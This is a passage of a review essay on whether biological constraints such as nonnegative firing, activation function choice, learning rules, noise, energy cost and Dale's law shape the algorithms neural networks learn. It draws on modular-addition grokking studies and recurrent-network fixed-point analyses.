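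Memorisation and the Fourier algorithm both fit the training data, so something other than fit must favour the Fourier algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation in which the Fourier solution produces larger output scores for the same total weight, so a weight penalty rewards it. Similarly, in the XOR task, the solution that needs less weight produces more correct output for the same total weight. The Fourier case is stronger evidence than the XOR calculation that a weight penalty can select an algorithm, because memorising answers is plainly a different algorithm from adding angles, as the Fourier solution does.

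In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) investigated why the general solution uses Fourier components. They looked for the weights that, for a fixed total weight size, maximise the network's smallest margin on any example. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. As the weight penalty approaches zero, the best solutions to the penalised problem approach this maximum margin.

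Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units, trained on every pair of numbers. Each unit squares its summed input, and total weight is measured as the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors. In every solution with the maximum margin, each unit uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one unit. Other weights can fit all the data without this structure, but they have a smaller margin.

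The activation function helps because squaring a sum produces a product:

(cos wa + cos wb)² = cos² wa + 2 cos wa cos wb + cos² wb.

The middle term is one of the products needed to add the angles. Morwani and colleagues have no theorem for ReLU networks, but in their experiments, a ReLU network trained with an ordinary L2 penalty also learned wave-shaped weights.

As with the XOR task, learning dynamics provide another explanation. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) analyses a two-layer network with squaring units and predicts that it learns Fourier components one at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each. This theory describes how training from small weights reaches a Fourier solution, whereas the margin theorem describes the best solution under a weight penalty, and neither depends on a biological cost.

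### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks with circular representations can still use different algorithms. They trained two versions of a one-layer ReLU transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always mixes the two inputs in the same way. The constant-attention version is equivalent to a ReLU network without attention.

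The version with ordinary attention used Nanda's method, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two numbers, as the angle-addition formulas require. Attention can do this because it multiplies values from the input by attention weights that also depend on the input. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds that an image-generating model, which receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum, similarly takes one factor of each product from the values and the other from the attention weights.

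The version with constant attention averaged the two points on the circle instead. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, and the angle of that line is half the angle of the sum. The factor in front can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Taking absolute values removes this ambiguity and helps the network double the angle. For instance, |cos θ| − |sin θ| has the same peaks, troughs and zeros as cos 2θ. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle. Its score for an answer c is

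|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c).

The pizza method works badly when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while the clock network was fully accurate.

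They confirmed the difference by comparing both formulas with the constant-attention network's scores. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Swapping the roles of a and b made almost no difference to the network's gradients (how the score responds to small changes in each input), as the pizza method predicts.

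The ReLU makes absolute values easy to compute, and attention makes multiplication easy. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the methods as they varied the network's width and the strength of attention. They also found networks that ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others whose number representations did not form a circle. The choice of algorithm here depends on which operations the architecture makes easy. The experiments did not vary energy cost or compare negative with nonnegative firing.

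### One algorithm or several

The clock and the pizza may not be separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, is 8. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves one. For instance, a pizza unit with frequency 15 modulo 59 responds strongly to numbers about four apart, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Units in clock networks respond in a similar pattern.

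*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) likewise finds that one simple form describes the first-layer units well in networks with and without attention. The two kinds of network can therefore have similar first-layer units, even if their later steps differ.

Whether the task or the architecture determines the algorithm depends on how finely the steps are divided. At a coarse level, clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, find the angle of the sum, and combine the results from several frequencies. The task largely determines this algorithm, and the architecture affects how the network carries out one of its steps. At a finer level, the architecture selects between two algorithms: clock networks multiply coordinates, while pizza networks average points and take absolute values. The difference is more than a relabelling of neurons, because a single pizza circle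 fails on pairs that a clock circle can handle.

Networks can also appear to use different algorithms because researchers analyse them with an unsuitable method. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found that networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a much messier method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this impression came from the Fourier transform used, which was suited to addition. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, a Fourier transform over these exponents reveals only a few frequencies and the same kind of circular addition.

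### When the learning rule changes

Sager and colleagues came closer to testing a biological constraint, because they changed the learning rule. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on addition modulo 31, holding back 40 per cent of the pairs for testing. Every learning rule that led to generalisation produced the same Fourier computation, which was different from the pizza method. These networks had no attention, so a lack of attention does not by itself force a network to use the pizza method.

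The learning rules differed in how many neurons carried out the computation. With backpropagation and Adam, a widely used optimiser, the first layer had about 154 effective neurons. This number measures how evenly the outgoing weights are spread over the layer. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron received one of equal size, the number rose to about 254, and test accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

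Weight decay explains much of this difference. It steadily shrinks each neuron's weights, so a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is strong enough to counter the shrinkage. Rescaling the decay for each neuron, instead of the learning signal, spread the computation out just as much. The way the penalty acts during training thus changed the implementation but not the algorithm. It also affected how quickly the networks learned subtraction afterwards. The concentrated networks took an average of 640 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 1,540 for the distributed ones.

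Other learning rules did change the algorithm. Feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random weights, so it does not need the exact information about downstream connections that backpropagation requires. Networks trained this way fitted all their training examples, but their accuracy on new ones stayed near zero for 15,000 epochs. Deep feedback control, another alternative to backpropagation, did lead to the Fourier algorithm.

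Sager and colleagues link the failure to weight decay. Once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay can normally remove weights that don't affect the training outputs. A learning signal that isn't the true gradient of the loss can hold those weights in place. At the end of training, the average size of these leftover weights was 5.3 to 8.5 for the rules that generalised and 26 to 135 for those that only memorised.

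Whittington and Dorrell guess that plasticity rules (the rules by which synapses change) play a lesser role in shaping the brain's algorithms. But in these networks, changing the plasticity rule by replacing exact error signals with random feedback led to memorising answers instead of learning to add. That is a larger change of algorithm than the switch from clock to pizza. However, the result comes from one small arithmetic task, and networks trained with deep feedback control learned the Fourier algorithm without standard backpropagation.

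## Networks that differ only in their activation function

Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule but not the units. A more direct test of nonnegativity is to change only whether a unit's activity can fall below zero, with the same task and learning rule. Researchers have mostly made this comparison in recurrent networks trained on simplified versions of neuroscience tasks.

*Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks* compares ReLU, the sigmoid (which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1) and softplus (a smoothed version of ReLU) on tasks that combine signals from two channels. All three were equally accurate and fast. Their performance alone gives no reason to doubt the assumption, made by many modellers, that the choice of activation function makes little difference. However, none of the three can output a negative value, and networks that perform equally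 well may still work differently inside.

### Fixed points

Researchers often study how a recurrent network works by finding its fixed points, which are states where activity stays the same as long as the input does. For example, a single tanh unit that feeds its activity back to itself with a weight of 2, so that y(t) = tanh(2y(t−1)), has fixed points at 0 and about ±0.96. The point at 0 is unstable because a small push away from it doubles at each step. The other two are stable because a small push away from either shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step. The unit can therefore store whether the last signal was positive or negative after the signal has gone.

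A single ReLU unit can't store a bit as a single tanh unit can. With the same feedback weight and a constant input of −1, its fixed points are 0 and 1, and only 0 is stable. Activity that starts above 1 grows without limit. In the 3-bit flip-flop task, a network has to remember the latest pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels. Tolmachev and Engel (2025) point out in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* that three tanh units are enough for this task, but a ReLU network therefore needs a larger circuit.

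Researchers search numerically for a trained network's fixed points, the states that its equations leave unchanged under each input. Near each fixed point, they approximate the network by a linear system. The system's eigenvalues, which are growth factors along particular directions, show whether a small disturbance shrinks, persists or grows. Together, the fixed points outline the computation, because activity settles at the stable ones and the unstable ones steer it one way or another.

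### One decision task, six kinds of network

Tolmachev and Engel suspected that differences in the geometry of neural activity, which others had treated as minor, might reflect different mechanisms. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi had argued in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) that the task and the activation function together determine this geometry. Tolmachev and Engel trained networks of 100 ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units, with and without Dale's law, which requires each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory. For each of these six kinds, they trained 100 networks and analysed the best 50, though the other 50 gave similar results. The training loss penalised squared activity in every network, including the tanh networks, to discourage high energy use.

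In the main task, the network made a decision that depended on context. On each trial, it received evidence about motion and colour, each of which could point left or right with a strength between −1 and 1. A context cue indicated which kind of evidence mattered, and the network had to report the direction of that evidence and ignore the other kind. With 15 strengths for each kind of evidence and two contexts, there were 450 conditions.

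Units in different networks do not correspond one to one, so the researchers reduced each network's activity to its ten main dimensions and measured how well pairs of networks could be aligned. They then mapped the networks so that similar ones lay close together. The tanh networks formed a cluster well away from the ReLU and sigmoid networks.

In the ReLU and sigmoid networks, activity stayed near its starting point while only the context cue was on, and spread out once the evidence arrived. In the tanh networks, activity separated by context immediately and then formed two sheets, one for each context. When the researchers plotted single units by their response profiles, ReLU and sigmoid units formed a cross with long arms, whereas most tanh units fell into one central cloud, with a few outliers.

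Some of the difference in these two comparisons comes from the shape of the activation function rather than from what the networks learned, which weakens the comparisons as evidence about learning. The same differences appeared in networks with shuffled connections and in untrained random networks, although training enlarged them.

The fixed points are better evidence, because they differed between trained networks with different activation functions but were largely indistinguishable between shuffled or untrained ones. Tolmachev and Engel computed them for 50 combinations of context and evidence. In trained ReLU and sigmoid networks, the stable points gathered at two extremes, one for each choice, with unstable points in between. The irrelevant evidence had only a small effect on their position. In trained tanh networks, the points spread almost evenly across each sheet, so the irrelevant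 evidence was still clearly present in the activity.

### Two ways to ignore a stimulus

To find out whether these differences amount to different mechanisms, Tolmachev and Engel distilled each of the ten best networks of each kind into a much smaller circuit of eight units with the same activation function. The circuit had to produce the correct outputs and reproduce the large network's activity through a linear map. They fitted each network at least 30 times from random starts and kept the best circuit. The circuits accounted for 95 to 97 per cent of the variance in the outputs. They accounted for less of the variance in the internal activity, from 71 per cent in ReLU networks without Dale's law to 92 per cent in tanh networks with it.

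In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context units inhibit the units that receive the irrelevant evidence. The inhibited units fall silent, so only the relevant evidence reaches the output.

The tanh circuits use saturation, the flattening of the tanh curve at its two ends. The context cue pushes the irrelevant units to the top of the curve and the relevant units to the bottom. Before the evidence arrives, the two groups' positive and negative activities cancel at the output. Relevant evidence then moves its units onto the steep part of the curve, which changes the output. Irrelevant evidence pushes its units further along the flat part, where their activity barely changes.

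A simplified example with one unit for each kind of evidence shows the difference. Suppose that the strongest stimulus in training has a strength of 2. In the ReLU circuit, context subtracts 2 from the irrelevant unit's input. In the tanh circuit, context adds 2 to the irrelevant unit's input and subtracts 2 from the relevant unit's. The table gives the change in activity that a stimulus causes:

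| Stimulus strength | ReLU, relevant | ReLU, irrelevant | Tanh, relevant | Tanh, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 1.96 | 0.04 |

Both circuits work within the training range. Beyond that range, a strong irrelevant stimulus overcomes the inhibition in the ReLU circuit, while the tanh circuit blocks irrelevant stimuli of any strength.

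Tolmachev and Engel tested this prediction in the full networks. Irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training biased the choices of the ReLU and sigmoid networks but did not affect those of the tanh networks.

### Why new inputs are informative

As in the XOR example, behaviour on new inputs can reveal that two networks use different algorithms. Swapping or rescaling units doesn't change a network's output on any input, so two networks that agree in training but disagree elsewhere must compute different functions. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that their algorithms differ, because they might follow the same steps with slightly different thresholds. The evidence is stronger here because the small circuits predicted which networks would fail and how.

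How much the methods differ depends on how finely one divides the steps, as with the clock and pizza methods of modular addition. All the networks block the irrelevant evidence and base the decision on the relevant evidence, but at a finer level, one method uses subtraction and the other uses saturation. The experiment supports the stronger claim, that a constraint on units can select the algorithm, only at this finer level.

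The sigmoid function saturates at both ends, as tanh does, but the sigmoid networks used inhibition. Saturation alone is therefore not enough to produce the tanh solution, which also relies on activities of opposite sign cancelling at the output.

That cancellation also depends on Tolmachev and Engel's decision to keep the input and output weights of every network at or above zero. When output weights can't be negative, positive activities can only add up, so a ReLU or sigmoid network could not have cancelled them as the tanh networks did. With unrestricted output weights, it could subtract one group's activity from the other's. The result therefore applies to nonnegative units combined with a nonnegative readout. Repeating the experiment with unrestricted output weights would show how much of the effect is due to the units alone.

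Tolmachev and Engel also compare the networks with people. In the Stroop effect, people make more errors when a strong but irrelevant feature conflicts with the one they have to report. ReLU and sigmoid networks are vulnerable to strong distractors in a similar way, but tanh networks are not. This fits the idea that impossible firing rates lead to unrealistic behaviour, but many other mechanisms would also make a network vulnerable to strong distractors.

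Tolmachev and Engel repeated the comparisons of activity and fixed points on two simpler tasks. In one, the network had to indicate whether a number was above 0.5, and in the other it had to remember a number and report it later. The networks again differed by activation function, which mattered considerably more than Dale's law. The sigmoid networks are harder to classify. Tolmachev and Engel report that they were consistently closer to ReLU than to tanh networks, but that their solutions often differed as much from those of ReLU networks as from those of tanh networks. The small circuits and the stronger stimuli come only from the context task, so the evidence for different algorithms is limited to that task.

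### Clusters in networks that learn many tasks

When one network learns many tasks, the activation function also affects how the tasks are divided among its units. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks and found that the units formed clusters. According to Tolmachev and Engel's summary of this and later work, ReLU networks develop clusters specialised for subsets of tasks, while tanh networks have broader tuning and noticeably fewer clusters.

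In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied what such clusters do. They trained networks on 15 related tasks, mostly with softplus units and L2 penalties on activities and weights. In one task, the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay and responds in that direction. In another, it responds in the opposite direction.

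A network trained on these two tasks used the same ring of fixed points to store the direction in both. While the stimulus was on, activity moved towards a different fixed point in each task, and then joined the shared ring at the place for the correct response. Driscoll and colleagues checked that the ring was the same by gradually changing the task instruction from one task to the other and following the fixed points as they moved. They call such a reusable piece of dynamics a motif. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared their motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

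They found shared motifs in every network design. When activity had to be positive, each motif was carried out by its own cluster of units, and removing a cluster impaired only the computations that relied on it. They also reported that the modular organisation of their 15-task networks did not depend on the activation function. These findings are compatible if "modular organisation" refers to how tasks share motifs, and the positivity constraint determines whether separate groups of units carry them out. On that reading, the constraint changes the implementation but not the algorithm, which supports only the weaker claim.

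However, positive activity does not guarantee clusters. In the conference abstract *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, Langdon and Engel (2025) describe a proof that links the number of cell types in a recurrent network to the number of dimensions its activity occupies. As the variance outside the first n dimensions approaches zero, the number of types approaches n. This holds for firing rates but not for the inputs that the activation function converts into rates. They report confirming this result in trained networks and in recordings from mice. If they are right, units can show seemingly random mixtures of variables only when the population's activity has many dimensions.

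### A shared skeleton

The best-known evidence that architecture matters little comes from Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 random starts for every combination of four recurrent architectures, two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three network sizes and four strengths of L2 penalty.

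They first measured how well a linear map could align the activity of two networks. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. But a trained network could be more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with the other activation function, so this measure can't show that two networks have learned different solutions. Tolmachev and Engel's comparison of trajectories has the same problem.

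The fixed points were much more alike. The flip-flop task has eight combinations of three bits to remember, and a typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, with unstable points between them. The researchers started each network close to each fixed point 100 times and recorded where its activity went. The resulting graphs of points and the routes between them were very similar across architectures and activation functions. The researchers left out the fewer than 10 per cent of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points. In a task that required a sine wave of a given frequency, the fixed points did not differ systematically either.

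In the third task, which resembled Tolmachev and Engel's, the network had to add up one of two noisy signals over time and ignore the other. The networks did this with approximate line attractors, which are rows of fixed points along which activity can move and stay. Simple recurrent networks kept the running total along a single direction, while the more complex architectures spread it over many. The arrangement of fixed points clustered by activation function, but not strongly by architecture. The study usually cited for universality therefore found an exception in the kind of task where Tolmachev and Engel later found two mechanisms.

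Two networks with matching graphs may still have different circuits, because a graph records which states lead to which, but not where the states lie or what moves activity between them. Tolmachev and Engel conclude that matching graphs do not show that two networks solve a task the same way.

### Different algorithms from the same units

Networks with the same units can also solve a task in different ways. In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 simple recurrent networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses and must produce a third after the same interval. Some networks timed the two intervals with separate paths of activity. Others used one path for both. In these networks, the first pulse started a countdown from the longest interval in training, and the second moved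 activity back to an earlier point on the path.

Both methods worked for the training intervals of 20 to 50 steps. With longer intervals, a network that used one path could respond before the second pulse arrived, because its countdown had run out. Networks with identical training settings differed in this way, so random initialization was enough to change the algorithm. For each task, the 400 networks fell into only a few types.

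Turner and colleagues attribute the contrast with Maheswaranathan's results to differences between the tasks and to their own use of unexpected inputs. Their findings also mean that comparing activation functions requires many networks of each kind, as Tolmachev and Engel used, because one ReLU network and one tanh network may differ by chance.

On other tasks, chance makes almost no difference to what a network learns, because training tends to produce simple solutions. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 tanh networks to add up one of two signals, using four scales of initial weights and ten random starts for each. Every network learned the line attractors that earlier researchers had found.

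They then trained another network on the same task, adding a penalty that was high if the new network's activity could linearly predict an earlier network's activity. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that produces the output, since any successful network must share it. The new network solved the task with oscillations rather than using fixed points to store the running total. On the flip-flop task, the same penalty produced networks that remembered three bits without stable fixed points. Some of the alternative solutions did better than the usual ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

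All these networks had tanh units, so such networks can solve these tasks with at least two algorithms, but the training procedure almost always produces the same one. An activation function, like the training procedure, makes some solutions more likely but does not determine which one a network learns.

Whittington and Dorrell suggest that trained networks often match the brain because this poorly understood bias towards simplicity favours biological solutions. Qian and Pehlevan are less sure, because networks trained on memory tasks nearly always hold information in steady activity, whereas recordings show that brain activity during memory can change continually. The added penalty has no known counterpart in biology, so the alternative solutions are hypotheses to compare with recordings.

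### Learning from rewards

Animals usually learn such tasks from rewards, while most of these networks learn from a correct answer supplied at each moment. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, compared these two ways of learning on a context-dependent decision task like Tolmachev and Engel's and on a simpler decision task. All their networks had 250 ReLU units and trained until they reached 95 per cent accuracy. One group adjusted its weights to increase reward (reinforcement learning), and the other learned from the correct answers (supervised learning).

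The researchers then held the stimulus on for longer than usual. Activity in the supervised networks nearly always settled at a fixed point, while activity in the reinforcement-trained networks often kept oscillating, especially when the evidence was weak. A wider range of initial weights made oscillations much more common in the reinforcement-trained networks but had little effect on the supervised ones. The reinforcement-trained networks also formed groups of about equal size for evidence in the two directions, while the groups in the supervised networks were uneven in size.

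Kononov and colleagues believe that the oscillations help networks weigh ambiguous evidence, but they acknowledge that the oscillations could be a by-product. Finding out would require suppressing them and measuring performance. The comparison does show that nonnegative units can settle into different dynamics on the same task, depending on how they learn. A supervised ReLU network may therefore not have the same dynamics as an animal that learned from rewards, even if the network's firing rates are realistic.

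### Slots and an external memory

Adding an external memory to a network affects its algorithm more obviously than changing its activation function does. In Whittington and Dorrell's example of sequence memory, ordinary recurrent networks learn slots, while networks with an external memory learn to track their position. A network that stores four letters from a ten-letter alphabet in slots needs a different pattern of activity for each of the 10,000 possible sequences.

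An external memory, such as a Hopfield network, stores patterns in its connections and can complete a stored pattern from part of it. The recurrent part can therefore store each letter with its position in this memory, and later retrieve the letter by returning to that position. For four letters, the recurrent part's activity needs to distinguish only four positions, whatever the letters are. Updating the position at each step is a form of path integration.

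In the context task, tanh and ReLU networks both represent the context and the evidence, but differ in whether they block one stimulus by inhibition or saturation. The two kinds of network in the sequence task differ much more, because their activity represents different things. With the extra memory, the recurrent network doesn't need to keep the items in its activity.

In this example, the architecture favours slots over path integration, and nonnegativity then affects how the slot algorithm arranges its contents among neurons. According to Whittington and Dorrell, nonnegativity, energy cost and the range of the data together explain when the slots in prefrontal cortex use perpendicular patterns of activity.

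## Noise, excitatory and inhibitory cells, and wiring length

Whittington and Dorrell expect that only a few biological constraints, including nonnegativity and energy use, determine which algorithm a brain learns. They are reluctant to commit to which constraints don't, but their candidates are noise, cell types and axon length.

### The details on their lists

They expect these details to play a lesser role in most cases known so far: ion channels, spikes as opposed to rates, plasticity rules, dendrites, glia, signalling pathways inside cells, gene expression, the balance of excitation and inhibition, and oscillations. They think other details shape the implementation but not the algorithm: local microcircuits, the layers of the cortex, neurotransmitters, and neuromodulation (the release of chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond).

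They also acknowledge exceptions. Some neurons compute with the timing of their spikes, and one experiment they cite found that odours became harder to tell apart when the neurons encoding them stopped firing in synchrony. Some neurons produce more than one kind of electrical event. In the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, for example, the duration of one kind of spike affects how much the animal learns. Dopamine can tag memories at synapses and so influence which ones the brain later replays.

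These lists are informed guesses. Neither includes noise, and parts of them already look doubtful. Sager and colleagues' results with random feedback are evidence against putting plasticity rules on the first list. The dopamine exception raises doubts about the second, because choosing which memories to replay looks like a step in an algorithm.

### Noise and the cost of firing

A real neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same input. In *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues varied the noise in recurrent networks and the penalty on their firing to see what happened to information that the task did not require.

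On each trial, one of two colours appeared first, and then a thick or thin square or diamond joined it. Whether a reward followed depended on the XOR of colour and shape, and width was irrelevant. Colour mattered only once the shape appeared, and it stayed on the screen, so the network could ignore it until then.

The networks had 50 ReLU units, which followed

τ dx/dt = −x + Wr + h + b + ση, with r = max(x, 0).

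Here x is the activity below and above threshold, r the firing rate, h the stimulus, η random noise and σ its strength. The loss was the error during the reward period plus (λ/2) Σ‖r‖², summed over the whole trial, so λ sets the price of firing. The researchers trained ten networks at each of 25 combinations of σ and λ, and measured how well a linear readout could recover each feature from the firing rates:

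| Noise | Cost of firing | Colour, before the shape appears | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Strong | Strong |
| High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Low | High | Strong | Weak |
| Medium | Medium | Weak | Weak |

Nearly all the combinations gave high performance, except those with both high noise and a high cost. No combination suppressed colour more than width.

A simplified linear model explains part of the pattern. Let γ be the distance between the population's average responses to the two values of a relevant stimulus, and α the same distance for an irrelevant one. The firing penalty includes λγ²/4 and λα²/4. A larger α increases this penalty without improving accuracy, so the best α is zero. However, the pressure towards zero is proportional to λ, so when λ is small, training does little to remove a response that the random starting weights happened to produce.

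The relevant response has to balance accuracy against cost. With α at zero, the best linear readout is correct with probability Ψ(γ/2σ), where Ψ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the best γ satisfies

γ exp(γ²/8σ²) = 1/(√(2π) σλ).

For λ = 1, this gives a γ of 0.42 when σ is 0.1, 0.70 when σ is 0.35, and 0.39 when σ is 1. The corresponding accuracies are 98, 84 and 58 per cent. The signal is stronger under moderate noise than under weak noise, but it weakens again when noise is very strong because a reliable signal would require too much firing.

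Suppressing colour is harder than suppressing width, because the network needs colour later in the trial. Stroud and colleagues found that colour inputs tended to push units below their threshold, where they neither fire nor cost anything. A circuit of two ReLU units illustrates how this can work. Suppose that blue adds −1 to the first unit's input and −3 to the second's, and green does the reverse. A square adds 2 to the first unit and a diamond adds 2 to the second:

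| Stimulus | Inputs | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Blue alone | −1, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Green alone | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Blue square | 1, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Blue diamond | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Green square | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Green diamond | −3, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both units stay silent when only the colour is shown, but the colour determines how they respond to the shape that follows. The sum of the two rates solves the XOR problem, while a linear readout can recover the colour from the last four rows only 75 per cent of the time. Stroud and colleagues report the same perfect XOR decoding and 75 per cent colour decoding for their own two-unit networks. The mechanism needs a lower limit on firing rates but not the exact shape of a ReLU, since networks with a tanh shifted to stay above zero behaved similarly. It also resembles the way Tolmachev and Engel's ReLU networks silenced irrelevant evidence.

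The researchers compared the networks with 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, recorded starting with the first session in which the animals saw the task. Between the first and second halves of the sessions, the XOR signal grew stronger, while width and early colour became harder to decode. Firing rates also fell, and after learning, colour alone did not raise them significantly above their level before the stimulus. Networks with medium noise and a medium penalty on firing changed most like the neurons. In networks with low noise and a low penalty, decoding hardly changed.

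eLife's editors called the analysis of the networks valuable but judged the evidence that the same mechanisms operate in prefrontal cortex incomplete. One of the reviewers of Stroud and colleagues' paper objected that the colour signal could have weakened for reasons unrelated to energy. Another suggested that the irrelevant information might already be missing from the signals that reach prefrontal cortex, and wanted to see the responses of single neurons. Stroud and colleagues accepted both possibilities, but replied that every real circuit has to contend with noise and energy costs.

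Their own controls give the first objection some support. Changing the strength of the initial input weights had much the same effects as changing the noise, so a match with one setting of noise and cost doesn't identify the cause.

The drop in decoding means that the population carries different information, not just that different neurons do different things, because rotating a population's activity leaves a linear readout just as good as before. The networks may still use the same algorithm, since the comparison does not establish whether those with strong and weak colour signals compute the XOR by different steps.

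### One sign per neuron

Units in most artificial networks can excite some targets and inhibit others. Under Dale's law, a neuron does one or the other to all its targets, because it releases the same transmitters at all its synapses. Modellers usually impose the law by writing the recurrent weights as

W = QD,

where Q has no negative entries and D is a diagonal table of signs, +1 for an excitatory unit and −1 for an inhibitory one. Suppose that the first of two units sends weights of size 0.5 and 0.3 and the second sends 0.2 and 0.4. If the first is excitatory and the second inhibitory, then

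W = [0.5, −0.2; 0.3, −0.4].

Each column holds the outgoing weights of one unit, which all have the same sign. Any entry of Q that becomes negative during training is set to zero.

Dale's law does not rule out any algorithm if the network has enough units. A unit with outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 can be split into two copies with identical inputs, one connected to the first target with weight 0.5 and the other to the second with weight −0.3. The copies always have the same activity, so their targets receive the same input as before. Splitting every unit this way gives a network of at most twice the size that obeys Dale's law and computes the same thing. The copies use extra energy, so another solution could need less, but that effect comes from the constraint on energy rather than from Dale's law.

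Enforcing Dale's law in a model network also requires nonnegative activity. A tanh unit with only positive outgoing weights lowers its targets' input whenever its activity is negative, so fixing the sign of its weights doesn't make it excitatory.

Earlier attempts to train networks under Dale's law often gave unstable training or worse performance. In *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute these problems to fixing each unit's sign at the start and drawing the initial weights from distributions that make activity grow too fast from step to step. Their network, EISep, learns the signs along with the weights. During training, a unit's sign can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but all its outgoing weights share it. An added penalty pushes each sign towards −1 or 1, and the signs mostly settle within the first quarter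 of training.

On a set of 20 cognitive tasks, EISep with 64 units reached 97.0 per cent accuracy, and an unconstrained network reached 96.5 per cent. The unconstrained network also reached 97 per cent when it started from a similar distribution of weights. Older designs that obey Dale's law scored between 61 and 83 per cent. EISep tolerated higher learning rates than the unconstrained network but did worse at low ones.

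The advantage was clearer when the training signal was unstable. EISep forgot less when it learned four tasks in turn over ten rounds, and it earned higher rewards in two simulated control problems, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot run. Its advantage was much weaker on adding marked numbers, sorting and recognising handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues suggest that the constraint mainly steadies training, which helps little when training is already steady.

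Requiring one sign per unit does seem to matter. A variant in which every single connection chose its own sign had more freedom than EISep but did worse on the cognitive tasks, on learning in sequence and on control. The ability to change sign also matters. Wang and colleagues took the signs from a trained network, fixed them, and trained new weights from scratch. This worked about as well as EISep on the 20 tasks, but less well on tasks learned in sequence and much less well on control. Mature neurons do not generally switch between excitation and inhibition, so part of the benefit comes from a freedom that the brain lacks. (Wang and colleagues compare the early sign changes to development, but call the analogy only conceptual.)

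The constraint also affected the wiring. When EISep had to choose the stronger of two noisy signals, its units formed two groups, each exciting itself and inhibiting the other, as in standard models of competition between choices. The unconstrained network had no such clear groups. This difference makes the constrained circuit easier to interpret, but it does not establish that the unconstrained network decides by another method. The evidence on Dale's law therefore concerns ease of training and implementation. Tolmachev and Engel's comparison, in which the activation function mattered considerably more than Dale's law, is consistent with this.

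Whittington and Dorrell group Dale's law with the constraints that break permutation symmetry, since an excitatory neuron cannot swap places with an inhibitory one. That holds when the signs are fixed, but in EISep any two units can swap places if they take their signs with them, so the symmetry remains. Whittington and Dorrell also suspect that some specialised cell types that look genetically determined would emerge anyway from nonnegativity and energy cost.

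In vision networks, the sign of a connection is related to what it conveys. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce, in *Feature segregation by signed weights in artificial vision systems and biological models*, measured how consistently each unit's outgoing weights share a sign in networks trained to recognise photographs. Networks with more consistent signs in their output layer were more accurate, but this correlation does not show whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Removing positive inputs disrupted the structure of objects, while removing negative inputs mainly changed background textures.

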